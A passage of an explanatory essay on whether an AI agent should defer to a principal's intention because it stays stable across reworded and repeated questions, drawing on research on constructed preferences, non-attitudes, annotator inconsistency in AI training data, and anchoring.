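# Whether the stability of a person's stated intention shows that an AI should defer to it

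## What do "authority" and "stability" mean for an answer given to an AI?

An AI agent is a program that acts for someone, called its principal, by doing things like paying bills, answering letters, and buying and selling. No set of instructions covers every case, so an agent often has to ask its principal what to do, and the answer may depend on how and when it asks. One proposed safeguard is to ask more than once, in different words and after some time, and to defer only if the answer stays the same. Whether this consistency is good evidence that the answer deserves deference is a question for psychology and philosophy as much as for computer science, and doctors and courts have long faced versions of it.

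Suppose a principal, Ana, has asked an AI agent to manage her affairs. A buyer makes an offer for the family house, and the agent asks her whether to sell, once describing the money she would gain and once describing the home she would give up. Two weeks later it asks again. Each reply is an elicited intention, meaning what a principal says she intends when an AI asks, whether or not she had already decided.

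Ana's answer is stable if it stays the same both when the choice is reworded (reframing) and when she is asked again later (delay). The agent can observe stability by comparing her replies, but nobody can directly measure whether an answer deserves deference, so stability serves as a proxy.

Both checks are more complicated than they sound. Paul Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) describes two requirements that theories of rational choice place on preferences. They should not depend on how someone describes the options (description invariance) or on the method of asking (procedure invariance). Reframing tests description invariance. Asking Ana whether she accepts the offer, and then asking for the lowest price she would take, would test procedure invariance. A fair reframing must also keep the facts the same. If the wording about the home reminds Ana that her brother has nowhere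 else to stay, she has a new consideration, and a new answer may be sensible.

The length of the delay matters. People's preferences shift while they are making a decision, and Simon et al. (2008) found that these shifts had returned to baseline a week later and, in a second experiment, within 15 minutes. If the agent asks Ana again after five minutes, her first round of thinking could still be influencing her answer. After two weeks it probably would not be, but by then the roof may have leaked or the buyer may have raised the bid, and the agent would be asking about a different choice.

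### Intentions, preferences and values

Ana could answer the agent's question from several states of mind. A preference, as economists and many AI researchers use the word, is only an ordering of two options. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call the concept thin. It leaves out why someone ranks one option above another, and it can mean a disposition to choose, a liking, or an all-things-considered judgement. The ranking draws on the person's values, which for Ana might be security in old age or loyalty to the place where her parents raised her.

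An intention is a settled plan to act. Malle and Knobe (2001) contrast it with desire, since a person can desire world peace without having decided to do anything about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), an intention is more than the strongest desire because it carries a commitment, which the philosopher Michael Bratman stressed in his work on plans. Ana might for years prefer selling to keeping and never intend to sell. The same entry describes "pure intending", as when someone intends to write a book review but hasn't yet opened the book. This is one reason the agent has to ask Ana what she intends. She may have decided to sell next spring before anything in her letters or bank account shows it.

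*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) sorts what people want into four layers: momentary wants, practical goals, longer commitments (which include plans and intentions) and abstract values. These layers can conflict. If Ana says "yes, sell it" when she is weary after a day of repairs, she may be expressing a wish for relief rather than a plan. Asking her again in two weeks may not reveal that her answer was mistaken for a plan, since she may be just as weary then.

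### Evidence and authority

Suppose Ana tells the agent to sell her house. This gives the agent information, because Ana is better placed than anyone to know what she intends. It also gives the agent a reason to act, because the house is hers. People use the word "authority" for both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes theoretical authority, such as a doctor's on a diagnosis, which gives others reason to believe something, from practical authority, which gives them reason to do something. Most theorists hold that the reasons a practical authority gives are content-independent, meaning that they come from who issued the directive, whatever it directs. On the philosopher Joseph Raz's influential account, they also displace some competing reasons instead of merely outweighing them. If Ana says "keep the house", the agent's calculation that the offer is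 excellent no longer counts as a reason to sell. A court order would still count, because Ana has no authority to override it. The entry is about states and their subjects, but it notes that individuals have a similar power, since consenting to someone's use of their property makes that use permissible.

An answer has authority, in the strict sense, when the agent ought to act on it because the principal gave it, even if the agent would have judged otherwise. Ana's answer can also be evidence about her mind, but an answer can have authority or provide evidence, either one without the other.

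Suppose Ana tells the agent not to sell her house because she is quietly arranging a sale to her cousin and wants the agent to stay out of it. Her answer is misleading evidence of her intention, since she does intend to sell, but the agent must still leave the house off the market. Now suppose Ana's brother has threatened her, and she has decided to sell to get rid of him. Her "sell" is sincere and accurate, yet it gives the agent little reason to go ahead. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, makes the point with the example of a robber, who gains no right to a wallet however enthusiastically the victim hands it over.

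Another difference, which Gertler observes in *Agency and self-knowledge*, is that privileged knowledge of a mind comes in degrees, whereas taking responsibility for an intention is all or nothing, and only the person who has the intention can do it. In Gertler's example, Nigella wants her brother Nigel to buy the groceries, so she persuades him to plan to cook dinner. She has caused his intention and knows all about it, but she cannot avow it or answer for it as her own. An AI agent that talked Ana into selling would be in the same position.

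Whether it makes sense to ask Ana again depends partly on why her answer should bind the agent. Enoch grounds the power of consent in autonomy, which he divides into sovereignty, or having the last word, and nonalienation, or having one's deep commitments determine what happens. The two usually go together, but if Ana is devoted to the house and sells it in a weak moment, she keeps her sovereignty while acting against her commitments. If her answer binds the agent because she has the last word, her first reply was enough, and asking again looks like a refusal to listen. Asking again makes more sense if her answer binds because it fits her deep commitments, since she is less likely to repeat an answer that came from a passing mood.

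### When there was no intention before the question

So far we have assumed that Ana had an intention for the agent to learn, but she may have had none. Slovic reviews about two decades of research on constructed preferences, which people form while answering rather than retrieve from memory. He opens with a joke about three baseball umpires, borrowed from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler. One umpire calls pitches as he sees them, another as they are, and the third says "they ain't nothing till I call them". Slovic thinks the research fits the third umpire best.

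Much of the evidence comes from gambles. Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people in a Las Vegas casino a pair of bets. The safer bet gave an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The long shot gave a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Both bets are worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But when people had to name the lowest price they would accept for each bet, they priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% did so.

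These people preferred the safer bet, H, to the long shot, L, yet set a higher price on L. If pricing and choosing measured the same thing, each bet would be worth its price to them, and their preferences would be circular: they would prefer H to L, value L the same as its price, prefer that price to the lower price of H, and value the price of H the same as H. Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman later found that only about 10% of such reversals involved truly circular preferences. In the rest, procedure invariance had failed, meaning that the price and the choice did not measure the same thing.

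In an experiment closer to Ana's case, Irwin, Slovic and colleagues had people choose between cleaner air and a computer upgrade, and also put a cash value on each. In 41% of cases, people chose the cleaner air but priced the computer upgrade higher. Slovic's explanation is that people look for reasons when they choose, and the nobler reasons favour clean air, whereas a computer already brings a price to mind. Similarly, Ana may talk about her parents' garden if an agent asks her to choose, but about the market if it asks her for a figure.

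Slovic lists homes among the choices for which people have no "master list" of preferences to read from. Ana is undecided, like most homeowners, who have never decided whether to sell. If she nevertheless had firm rankings, the agent could work out from them what she would decide. But if she builds the rankings as she answers, the agent's wording helps shape them, and there is no earlier preference for a better question to uncover. Kanwal and Tran conclude that eliciting a preference is itself an intervention. The philosopher Douglas MacLean, whose work Slovic discusses, had similarly concluded that a doctor who frames the options and asks for a decision helps construct the patient's preference, and should do so consciously and without dominating.

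How far this applies to Ana depends partly on what "constructed" means. The review article *Values and preferences* argues that if it means sensitive to context, then all preferences are constructed. The stronger claim, that no preference existed beforehand, is more troubling but surely covers fewer cases. Experimenters did eventually eliminate preference reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. *Constructing Stable Preferences* (Hoeffler and Ariely, 1999) defends a middle view, that people construct their preferences when a domain is new to them and settle into stable ones with experience. Ana is hard to place on that scale because she has lived in the house for decades but has never sold one. Hoeffler and Ariely also found that repeated choosing made preferences more stable, so an agent that asks three times may be producing some of the stability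 it measures.

Some designers of AI systems now start from the idea that people construct their preferences. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater they were to imagine buying. Every participant asked for help on at least one feature. People stated a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for a technical explanation. However, the study's formal model gives each user a target item from the start, so "constructing" a preference amounts to becoming aware of what one was after. The model also assumes that users never revise a preference once they have formed it, which Saracay and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. These assumptions may be adequate for a sweater, but in the case of the house, the agent needs to find out whether they hold. *Social Media Feed Elicitation*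 (2026), on systems that ask people what they want to see online, is more cautious and recommends that users be able to revise earlier answers before the system does anything high-stakes.

### Making up one's mind

The philosopher Richard Moran's book *Authority and Estrangement* gives a reason not to give an answer Ana put together on the spot less weight than one she has held for years. Moran (2004), in *Precis of Authority and Estrangement*, separates theoretical questions about one's own mind from deliberative ones. "What was I about to do?" is theoretical, and a person answers it by discovering a state that was already there. "What am I going to do now?" is deliberative, and she answers it by deciding.

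If someone asked Ana whether she intends to sell, she would ordinarily think about the house, the offer and her old age rather than search her memory for an intention. Moran uses the word "transparency" for this way of answering a question about one's own mind, by considering the reasons for and against the thing itself, and he calls the resulting answer an avowal. No one else's opinion of her can have the same standing, because she makes up her mind in reaching the answer. The agent can predict what she will intend or recommend something, but only her own conclusions settle her intention. Annalisa Coliva, another philosopher whom Gertler discusses, compares "I intend to" with "I promise to", because a rational person who sincerely says "I intend to" makes a commitment by saying it.

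On this view, even an answer that Ana formed thirty seconds ago can have full authority. It is accurate because her decision made it true, and she is answerable for it. Moran was writing about self-knowledge, not instructions to an agent, so the argument also needs the premise that the house is Ana's to sell.

Gertler (2011) objects in *Self-knowledge and the transparency of belief* that this method may generate new beliefs instead of revealing existing ones. The objection is about belief, but it also applies to an agent trying to find out what Ana already intended. It matters much less if the agent only needs to know what to do.

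Moran's own qualification matters more here. In *Replies to Heal, Reginster, Wilson, and Lear* (2004), he says that a person speaks with this authority only to the extent that her reasons determine her attitudes, and he calls the capacity "partial, fragile, and imperfect". On fraught subjects, a person may deliberate and reach no stable conclusion, or reach one that she suspects is not her abiding view. A childhood home may well be such a subject. If Ana's answer doesn't last two weeks, that is some sign that her reasons did not determine it, though she may also have thought of better ones.

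The same distinction makes repeated answers hard to interpret, because the agent cannot tell from three replies of "sell" whether Ana was remembering or deciding. If she treats the repeated question as theoretical and recalls what she said last time, a matching answer shows mainly that she remembers it. If she treats it as deliberative and weighs the sale again, a match shows something about her reasons, but the agent has reopened a matter that she had closed. Moran makes this point about a man who is ashamed of himself, whose shame is no longer settled once he asks whether he should feel so ashamed.

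### Four candidate tests

If a new answer can have authority and an old one can lack it, the agent needs some way to tell which answers to defer to. Stability is one candidate. Another is informedness, meaning whether Ana knows and understands the facts that bear on the choice, such as the tax on the sale and what she would pay in rent afterwards. The agent could also ask whether its own conduct produced the answer, for example through the order of its questions or what it chose to mention. A fourth candidate is endorsement of the process, meaning whether Ana accepts how the agent tests her answers. She might welcome being asked three times about her house or find it insulting.

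Kanwal and Tran similarly want people's values, as they develop alongside AI systems, to remain coherent, reflectively endorsed, epistemically grounded and bounded against manipulation. But these standards apply to how a person's values develop over time, while the agent has to judge one answer about one house. "Endorsed" also refers to the values themselves. Ana could stand by her decision to sell and still object to how the agent questioned her about it.

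An answer can pass one of these tests and fail another. Ana may say "sell" three times without having heard about the tax. Or she may know every figure, but only from an agent whose maker earns a commission on the sale. Stability is the only one of the four that the agent can check from the replies it already has, which explains much of its appeal.

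## Why treat a stable answer as one to defer to?

The case for deferring to a stable answer has to rest on what repetition shows, not on how easy stability is to test. The argument is that an answer has authority only if it expresses a view the person holds. People whose answers change with the wording or the day often have no view on the matter and reply because someone asked. Someone with no view is unlikely to give the same answer several times in a row. So if Ana says "sell" every time, under both descriptions and again two weeks later, that is evidence that she holds the view she states.

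In the opening premise, "holds" cannot mean "held before the agent asked", because people can answer a question about their intentions by deciding, as Moran pointed out. The premise rules out only answers with no decision or preference behind them. The condition it states is necessary but not sufficient, since an intention that Ana formed under her brother's threats would also meet it. At best, then, the argument shows that an answer has some decision or preference behind it, and how useful that is depends on how often people give answers that have none.

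### People who answer without a view

On some subjects, people very often give unstable answers. The classic evidence is in Philip Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), which draws on interviews with the same American voters in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if they had answered by tossing a coin.

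These people do not seem to have been gradually changing their minds. If they had been, their answers from 1956 should have predicted those of 1958 better than those of 1960, but they predicted both about equally well. Converse proposed that some people held firm views while the rest answered more or less at random to oblige the interviewer. This division closely fitted the answers to one question, about leaving housing and electric power to private business. Political scientists call the random answers non-attitudes. Later researchers have explained the shifting answers in other ways, such as by vague questions, but few doubt that some people answer without having a view.

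Some rough arithmetic shows why an agent might want to ask more than once. Suppose everyone either has a firm view and always repeats it, or answers by tossing a coin each time. If 13 people in 20 give the same answer twice, 6 of them have a view, and the other 7 are coin-tossers who matched by chance, as half of the 14 coin-tossers would on average. Fewer than half of the 13 therefore have a view. After a third interview, the 6 would still match, along with 3 or 4 of the coin-tossers, so people with views would make up about 63% of those who had never changed their answer. After a fourth, they would make up about 77%.

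Answers are much more stable when the questions are about everyday preferences. In *Confidence in Personal Preferences*, Koriat (2013) asked 41 students 60 such questions, including whether they would rather adopt a dog or a cat. The students answered each question five times, in two sessions a week apart, and repeated their first answer 97% of the time. When people repeat nearly every answer, stability hardly distinguishes one answer from another. The test is most useful on questions like Converse's, where many people have no real opinion. Ana's case falls somewhere between Converse's questions and Koriat's, because she knows her house well but has never tried to sell it.

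### Choosing the same thing under every description

Economists usually infer what people prefer from what they choose. The inference fails when people would have chosen differently under another frame, such as a different default or order of options, because the two choices cannot both show what they prefer. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, preserve part of the inference with a "consistency principle", under which someone who would choose the same option under every frame prefers that option. They draw no such conclusion about anyone whose choice would change.

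Goldin and Reck apply this to an American company that changed its pension plan in April 1998. Before the change, new employees had to sign up, and 49.1% were in the plan. Afterwards, the company enrolled them unless they opted out, and 85.9% were in it. No employee in the data faced both arrangements as a new recruit, so nobody could observe directly who would choose the same way under both. But Goldin and Reck assume that nobody rejects an option because it is the default. On that assumption, the 49.1% who signed up would also have stayed in under automatic enrolment, and the 14.1% who opted out would never have signed up. The default therefore made no difference to the choices of 63.2% of employees, and 77.7% of that group preferred to enrol.

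The choices alone don't show how many of the other 36.8% preferred the pension, which could be anywhere from none to all of them. Goldin and Reck estimated the share by making further assumptions about how these people resembled their more decided colleagues. They got about 71% under one set of assumptions and 56% under another. They note that some readers will want to stop before this step because they think people who follow the frame have no preference that ought to count.

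This approach is attractive for an agent because it needs no neutral wording. Ana's agent can describe the sale in terms of "the money you would gain" and then "the home you would give up". If she says "sell" under both descriptions, the agent has little need to work out which is fairer.

The consistency principle is an assumption, though, and Goldin and Reck describe a case in which it fails. People choose between a smaller sum now and a larger sum later, one of which is the default. Some people take whatever the default is. Others choose actively but impatiently. They take the smaller sum whichever option is the default, so they count as consistent, even though the larger sum would serve them better by their own long-term standards. Varying the default reveals only the mistakes that defaults cause. Similarly, asking Ana about the money and then about the home could show that the wording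 was swaying her, but it wouldn't reveal that she had badly underestimated her future rent, because she would make that mistake both times.

When an agent gives the same person both descriptions, their order can also affect what the person chooses. Ana, for example, may still be thinking about the money when she considers the home. The pension data avoided this problem because each employee saw only one arrangement.

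### Considered judgements

In moral philosophy, stability has served as a sign that a judgement is correct. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, Rawls (1951) wanted to test moral principles against the judgements that competent people already make, and he set seven conditions for a judgement to count as "considered". The judge must be safe from the consequences of the decision and have nothing to gain from it. The case must involve a real conflict of interests, and the judge must have looked carefully into the facts and heard from everyone concerned. The judge must feel certain of the judgement and must not have reached it by consciously applying an ethical principle. Finally, the judgement must be stable, meaning that competent judges at other times and places have decided similar cases the same way. Rawls included this last condition because it seems unreasonable to trust a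 judgement on which competent people disagree.

Rawls describes a more demanding kind of agreement than the agent can get from Ana. He has in mind many judges, already selected for intelligence, knowledge, open-mindedness and an ability to imagine other people's interests. If they agree, they are unlikely to have all made the same mistake. Ana's three replies come from one person, and whatever misled her the first time may well mislead her again. Rawls also lists inquiry into the facts as a separate condition, so he evidently did not expect stability to replace it.

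In another respect, Rawls's conditions are too strict for Ana. She would fail the first two because she has to live with the sale and stands to gain from it. Rawls excludes such judgements because fear and partiality distort judgements about justice. But the agent is not asking Ana what would be just, and she is entitled to be partial about her own house. Her answer does not have to be correct in Rawls's sense to have authority. We can still take from Rawls the point that agreement between answers is stronger evidence when the answers are independent of each other and people gave them under good conditions.

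### Intentions that settle a matter

Bratman's work on plans supplies an argument for stability that is separate from ruling out chance. People have limited time to deliberate, and they need to coordinate with others and with their own future selves. Intentions help because they settle questions. Once Ana intends to sell, she can stop weighing the offer and start finding a flat and deciding what to do with the furniture. The buyer, her brother and the agent can make plans too. None of this would work if she reopened the question every morning, so a sensible planner keeps to an intention unless something important changes. An agent that acts on Ana's passing mood may book a removal van for a move she then decides against.

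This argument applies even to an answer that reflected no existing reason or preference. Suppose two removal firms are equally good and Ana names one of them for no reason. Her choice was as arbitrary as the answers of people in Converse's survey who responded as if tossing a coin. But once she has settled on that firm, the agent should book it and has no reason to book the other. The premise that an answer must express something the person holds is therefore true in this case only if she can begin to hold it by giving the answer.

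However, Bratman's argument does not fit the proposed safeguard well. He calls a plan stable when the planner resists reopening it, but the agent would be measuring whether Ana gives the same reply after it has reopened the matter. If she had already settled the question, asking her three times would take away part of what she gained by settling it. An agent that followed Bratman would look for signs that she was already acting on her plan, such as visiting flats, and would ask again mainly when the facts had changed.

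Other people can also plan around an intention regardless of where it came from. If a persuasive estate agent talked Ana into selling and she never wavers, the removal firm can rely on her just as safely as if the idea had been hers. So Bratman's argument supports relying on a stable answer more than it supports believing that the answer is the person's own.

### Consistency as a test of AI training data

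AI developers already depend on the answers people give when asked. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers pay annotators to rate or compare a model's outputs, then train the model to produce what the annotators rated highly. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply Converse's worry to this practice and argue that many of the ratings express no preference at all. They list four marks of a genuine preference: the person's response stays the same over time, stays the same under equivalent wordings, predicts what the person does, and fits the person's related attitudes. Only the first two amount to stability. Ana's agent could also look for the other two by noticing whether she has begun to clear the attic and whether selling fits what she has said about her old age.

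To see how often people's ratings are inconsistent, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar items rated by the same annotator in two existing datasets: PRISM, where people rated chatbots' replies in conversation, and PluriHarms, where they rated how harmful various requests to an AI were. A pair of ratings counted as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent (19.9%), and in PluriHarms, 240 of 673 were (35.7%). One annotator rated the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a reworded request for much the same thing.

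They then examined 44 of the PRISM cases, in which the annotator had rated an identical reply to an identical prompt from the same model. They classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. Another 4 looked like carelessness or confusion about the task, and only 1 looked like a real but unsettled view. The classification depended partly on whether the researchers could imagine anyone having a stable preference about the content, which is easier to judge for a greeting than for a chatbot's opinion of Kanye West as a role model.

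The two headline rates are less firm than they look. Ghafouri and colleagues found that about 55% of pairs were inconsistent in a much larger pool of PRISM pairs, using the same similarity threshold. The PluriHarms figure covers only seven pairs of requests, and in four of them one request was more harmful than the other, so different ratings could be reasonable. On the three pairs that differed only in wording, annotators' ratings still differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time and by more than 30 points 17% of the time, which is a lot for a change of wording.

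Consistency checks also miss stable misunderstandings, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each may answer consistently, although the developer wanted to measure something else. Similarly, if Ana understands "sell the house" as "put it on the market and see what happens", and the agent understands it as "accept this offer", three matching answers won't resolve the misunderstanding. The agent would do better to ask her what she thinks will happen after she says yes.

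Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the more inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of the PluriHarms requests. This suggests that a developer who checked for consistency would train a noticeably different model. But here they measured inconsistency by how widely an annotator's ratings were spread within a theme such as privacy or self-harm, relative to a random selection of the same annotator's ratings, rather than by comparing repeated answers. An annotator who carefully separated mild privacy questions from serious ones could also have a wide spread. In a simulation with panels of five, 17 verdicts flipped when the panels came only from the steadier half of the annotators, and 11 when they came only from the less steady half. Some verdicts evidently change whenever the pool gets smaller, whichever half remains.

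The filter also makes the verdicts stricter, because the steadier annotators it keeps gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent annotators are more permissive. They may be people with more relaxed views, in which case the filter excludes those views. Or some of them may be answering at random, which would pull the ratings of very harmful requests towards the middle of the scale. We can't tell which from the averages alone. Goldin and Reck found a similar difference in the pension data, where the groups of employees who depended less on the default were keener to enrol.

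Even when an agent serves only one person, filtering for stable answers could favour some of her answers over others. Suppose the agent asks Ana three times whether to sell her house, and does nothing if her answers vary. She has to say "sell" all three times to sell, while a single "keep" is enough to stop the sale. That may be the right way to manage the risk of an irreversible step, but the agent should not assume that the outcome is what Ana wanted.

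An agent may also collect too few answers to judge whether a person is consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items before judging an individual annotator's consistency, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. They found that age, education, politics and personality explained almost none of the differences between annotators, so a developer could not use these traits to predict who would be consistent. Ana's agent has only one house to ask about, so it would be judging her on two or three repeats.

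### How much agreement can show

Psychologists who design tests distinguish reliability from validity. A reliable measurement gives the same result when someone repeats it, and a valid one reflects the thing that the tester wants to know. Stability is a kind of reliability, while the agent needs validity. The two are linked by an inequality from classical test theory:

validity ≤ √(reliability of the answers × reliability of the criterion)

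Validity here is the correlation between people's answers and a criterion, which is another measure of what the answers should reflect, such as what people later do. The inequality holds because each measurement combines a steady part with random error, which correlates with nothing. The observed correlation therefore equals the correlation between the two steady parts, multiplied by the square root on the right. Since no correlation can exceed 1, validity cannot exceed that square root. If the answers have a reliability of 0.81 and the criterion 0.64, validity can be at most 0.72.

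Reliability therefore sets an upper limit on validity but no lower limit. The case for stability is right that very unreliable answers cannot be very valid. But perfectly reliable answers can have a validity of zero, because what stays the same in them may be unrelated to the criterion. An agent that asked people their shoe size would get the same answers every time but learn nothing about who intends to sell a house.

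Suppose an agent asks Ana 100 yes-or-no questions about her affairs. Of her answers, 60 express her own view, 30 are random because she has no view, and 10 are planted, meaning that someone else's suggestion fixed the answer in her mind. The agent then asks every question twice more and keeps only the answers that are the same all three times. Ana occasionally changes her mind or misunderstands a question, so 90% of the answers that express her own view are kept. Planted answers are just as firm, so 90% of them are kept too. A random answer has a one-in-two chance of matching on each repeat, so 25% of those are kept. The table compares this mix with one in which 30 answers are planted and 10 are random.

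| Origin of the answer | First mix | Surviving two repeats | Second mix | Surviving two repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's own view | 60 | 54 | 60 | 54 |
| Chance | 30 | 7.5 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Planted | 10 | 9 | 30 | 27 |
| Share that are her own | 60% | 77% | 60% | 65% |

In the first mix, the test raises the chance that an answer is Ana's own from 60% to 77%. Further repeats would remove almost all of the remaining random answers, but they would leave her own answers and the planted ones in the same proportion of 60 to 10. The share of surviving answers that are her own therefore cannot rise above 86%, however often the agent asks. In the second mix the limit is 67%, which is barely better than not testing at all.

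The reason is that an answer is 3.6 times as likely to survive if it is Ana's own as if it is random (90% against 25%), but a planted answer is as likely to survive as her own. Repetition therefore helps the agent distinguish her own answers from random ones, but not from planted ones. To know where the limit lies, the agent would need to know how many of her answers someone had planted. It cannot work that out from her replies, so it would have to look at where the answers came from, including what it had told her itself.

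More repeats also lose more of Ana's own answers. If two repeats lose a tenth of them, and each further pair loses a tenth of those left, ten repeats will lose about four in ten.

The 25% figure probably also makes the test look better than it is. It assumes that someone without a view is equally likely to say yes or no, and that she starts afresh each time. If Ana tends to agree with the agent, and says yes four times out of five when she has no view, 52% of her random answers will survive two repeats. The share that are her own then falls from 77% to 69%. If she remembers her last answer and repeats it, her random answers may survive as often as her considered ones, in which case the test achieves nothing. Hoeffler and Ariely found that repeated choosing makes preferences more stable, so repeating the question may also cause an answer with little basis to start passing.

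Asking Ana how sure she is may not solve this problem. Koriat (2012) proposes in *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence* that a person choosing between two answers brings a handful of considerations to mind, picks the answer most of them favour, and feels more confident the larger that majority is. If so, Ana's confidence would show how likely she is to give the same answer again, but it would show whether the answer is right only when the considerations that come to mind tend to favour the right answer.

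Koriat tested this with questions that most people get wrong. Participants were more confident in right answers than wrong ones on general-knowledge questions that most of them got right, but the reverse was true on questions that most got wrong. The same pattern appeared within individuals when people compared the lengths of lines or the areas of shapes five times over. On comparisons that a person usually got wrong, that person was more confident when giving the wrong answer than when giving the right one. On one set of knowledge questions, participants' overall confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 12 percentage points but was about 13 points lower than the rate at which they repeated their answers.

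Questions about line lengths and general knowledge have correct answers, but nobody can look up whether Ana should sell. Even so, Koriat's students were also surer of the everyday preferences that they later repeated. Ana can't settle the matter by noticing that her answer feels like her own, either. *The feeling of preference* (Sela and Simonson, 2025) proposes that some choices feel as if they came from a genuine earlier preference, whatever their real basis. Rawls listed certainty and stability as separate conditions, but if Koriat is right, one person's certainty is largely a forecast of her own stability, so when Ana says that she is quite sure, the agent learns mainly that she would probably say the same thing next week.

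## Can the way a question is first asked produce a stable answer?

The example of the 100 questions assumed that planted answers are as likely as Ana's own to stay the same when a question is repeated. Experiments make this plausible. A number people happen to consider before answering, or a false record of what they said earlier, can shape answers that last for weeks.

### Steady prices from a stray number

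Anchoring occurs when an arbitrary number or suggestion influences the answer that follows it. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it showed. When people then estimated the percentage, the median was 45% for those who had considered 65% and 25% for those who had considered 10%.

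That question has a correct answer, which most people didn't know. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, applied the same method to what people want. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. For each product, the students said whether they would buy it for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then named the most they would pay. Some of the purchases were real, and the rules made naming an honest price the best strategy. Students whose digits were above the median named prices 57% to 107% higher than the rest, depending on the product. For the keyboard, the fifth of students with the highest digits offered $56 on average, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16.

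Such an effect can persist when people answer repeatedly, which is a problem for an agent that relies on stability. In a second experiment, 132 people heard a 30-second high-pitched scream through headphones. One group was first asked whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, another was asked about 50 cents, and a third was not asked such a question. Everyone then stated, nine times, the lowest payment they would accept to hear the sound for 10, 30 or 60 seconds, often hearing it again in between. On average, the 50-cent group asked for 60 cents, the 10-cent group for 40 cents and the third group for 44 cents. The amounts fell somewhat after the first few trials, but the gap between the groups did not close.

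Each time a person named a price, the computer checked it for consistency by asking whether they would accept 5 cents less or 5 cents more, and pointed out any answer that didn't fit. The prices also rose sensibly with the length of the sound, from 28 cents for 10 seconds to 66 cents for a minute. Ariely and colleagues call this pattern coherent arbitrariness, because people's answers were consistent with one another but depended on a starting level that could easily have been different.

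### Imprinting

Ariely and colleagues' explanation is that people often have a range of acceptable prices instead of a single one. Suppose a woman would pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for an ordinary bottle of wine, and between $10 and $50 for a better one. If someone asks whether she would buy the ordinary bottle for $25, her preferences don't settle the answer, but she has to give one. Once she says yes, she can infer that the better bottle must be worth more than $25 to her. Her arbitrary first answer becomes a precedent, and she then answers similar questions consistently with it. Ariely and colleagues call this process imprinting.

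Alternatively, people may treat each number as a hint about what the thing is worth, in which case the order of the hints should not matter. To compare the two explanations, the researchers played 44 people three different unpleasant sounds. Before pricing each sound, participants considered a suggested payment. The suggestions rose from 10 cents to 90 for half of the participants and fell for the other half.

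| Order of suggested payments | Average price, first sound | Average price, second sound | Average price, third sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¢, 50¢, 90¢ | 33.5¢ | 43.5¢ | 45.3¢ |
| 90¢, 50¢, 10¢ | 72.8¢ | 63.2¢ | 63.1¢ |

On the second sound, both groups had just considered 50 cents, yet their prices were still 20 cents apart. On the third, the people who had just considered 90 cents asked for less than those who had just considered 10 cents. The first suggestion had more influence than the latest one, even though it came with a different sound. If Ana is like these listeners, an agent that first suggests too low a figure cannot count on correcting its effect by mentioning a better one later.

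When asked a yes-or-no question about the first sound in this experiment, 55% of people said they would listen again for 10 cents and 73% for 90 cents, a difference small enough to be chance. By the third sound, the figures were 41% and 82%. People began to respond clearly to the amount only after they had a price of their own to compare it with. To someone who saw only the answers about the third sound, people's preferences would have looked settled.

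Asking several people does not help if they all started from the same number. In another experiment, groups of six to eight people bid against each other to be paid for hearing the noise. Bids within each group grew closer together over nine rounds, but the groups that started from a dollar stayed well above those that started from 10 cents. If Ana's brother and cousin heard the same opening figure she did, their agreement with her adds little.

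Ana is choosing whether to sell rather than naming a price, but Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2005), in *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, found that a first question can also affect whether people want something. Ariely told his students that he would be giving a poetry reading. He asked some whether they would pay $2 to attend, and others whether they would attend if they were paid $2. All then learned that the reading was free. Of those asked about paying, 35% wanted to know when and where it was, compared with 8% of the others.

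In a later version, 81 students first heard a minute of the poetry. They could see both questions on the sheet and knew that the last digit of their social security number decided which one they answered. Of those who had considered paying, 49% would attend for free, compared with 9% of those who had considered being paid. Because the groups were divided by chance, the answers of at least roughly 40% of the students must have depended on the question. The researchers did not ask again weeks later, so these experiments show only that a first question can turn a no into a yes, not that the yes would last. Still, an agent could easily influence Ana's answer in a similar way by asking what someone would have to pay her to leave the house, or what she would give to stay in it.

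### Does waiting help?

All the answers so far came within a single session, but Ana's agent would wait two weeks. The wait might help, since Simon et al. found that shifts in people's preferences during a decision disappeared within a week. In *Uninformative Anchors Have Persistent Effects on Valuation Judgments*, Yoon and Fong (2019) directly tested whether anchoring fades too.

In the first main study, 150 students considered buying six products, such as a computer mouse and a restaurant dinner, at a random price below $100. They then named the most they would pay for each. Every extra dollar in the random price raised what they would pay by about 24 cents. When they came back four or eight weeks later, the figure was about 12 cents. Nearly all of the decline happened in the first week, and the effect then held steady.

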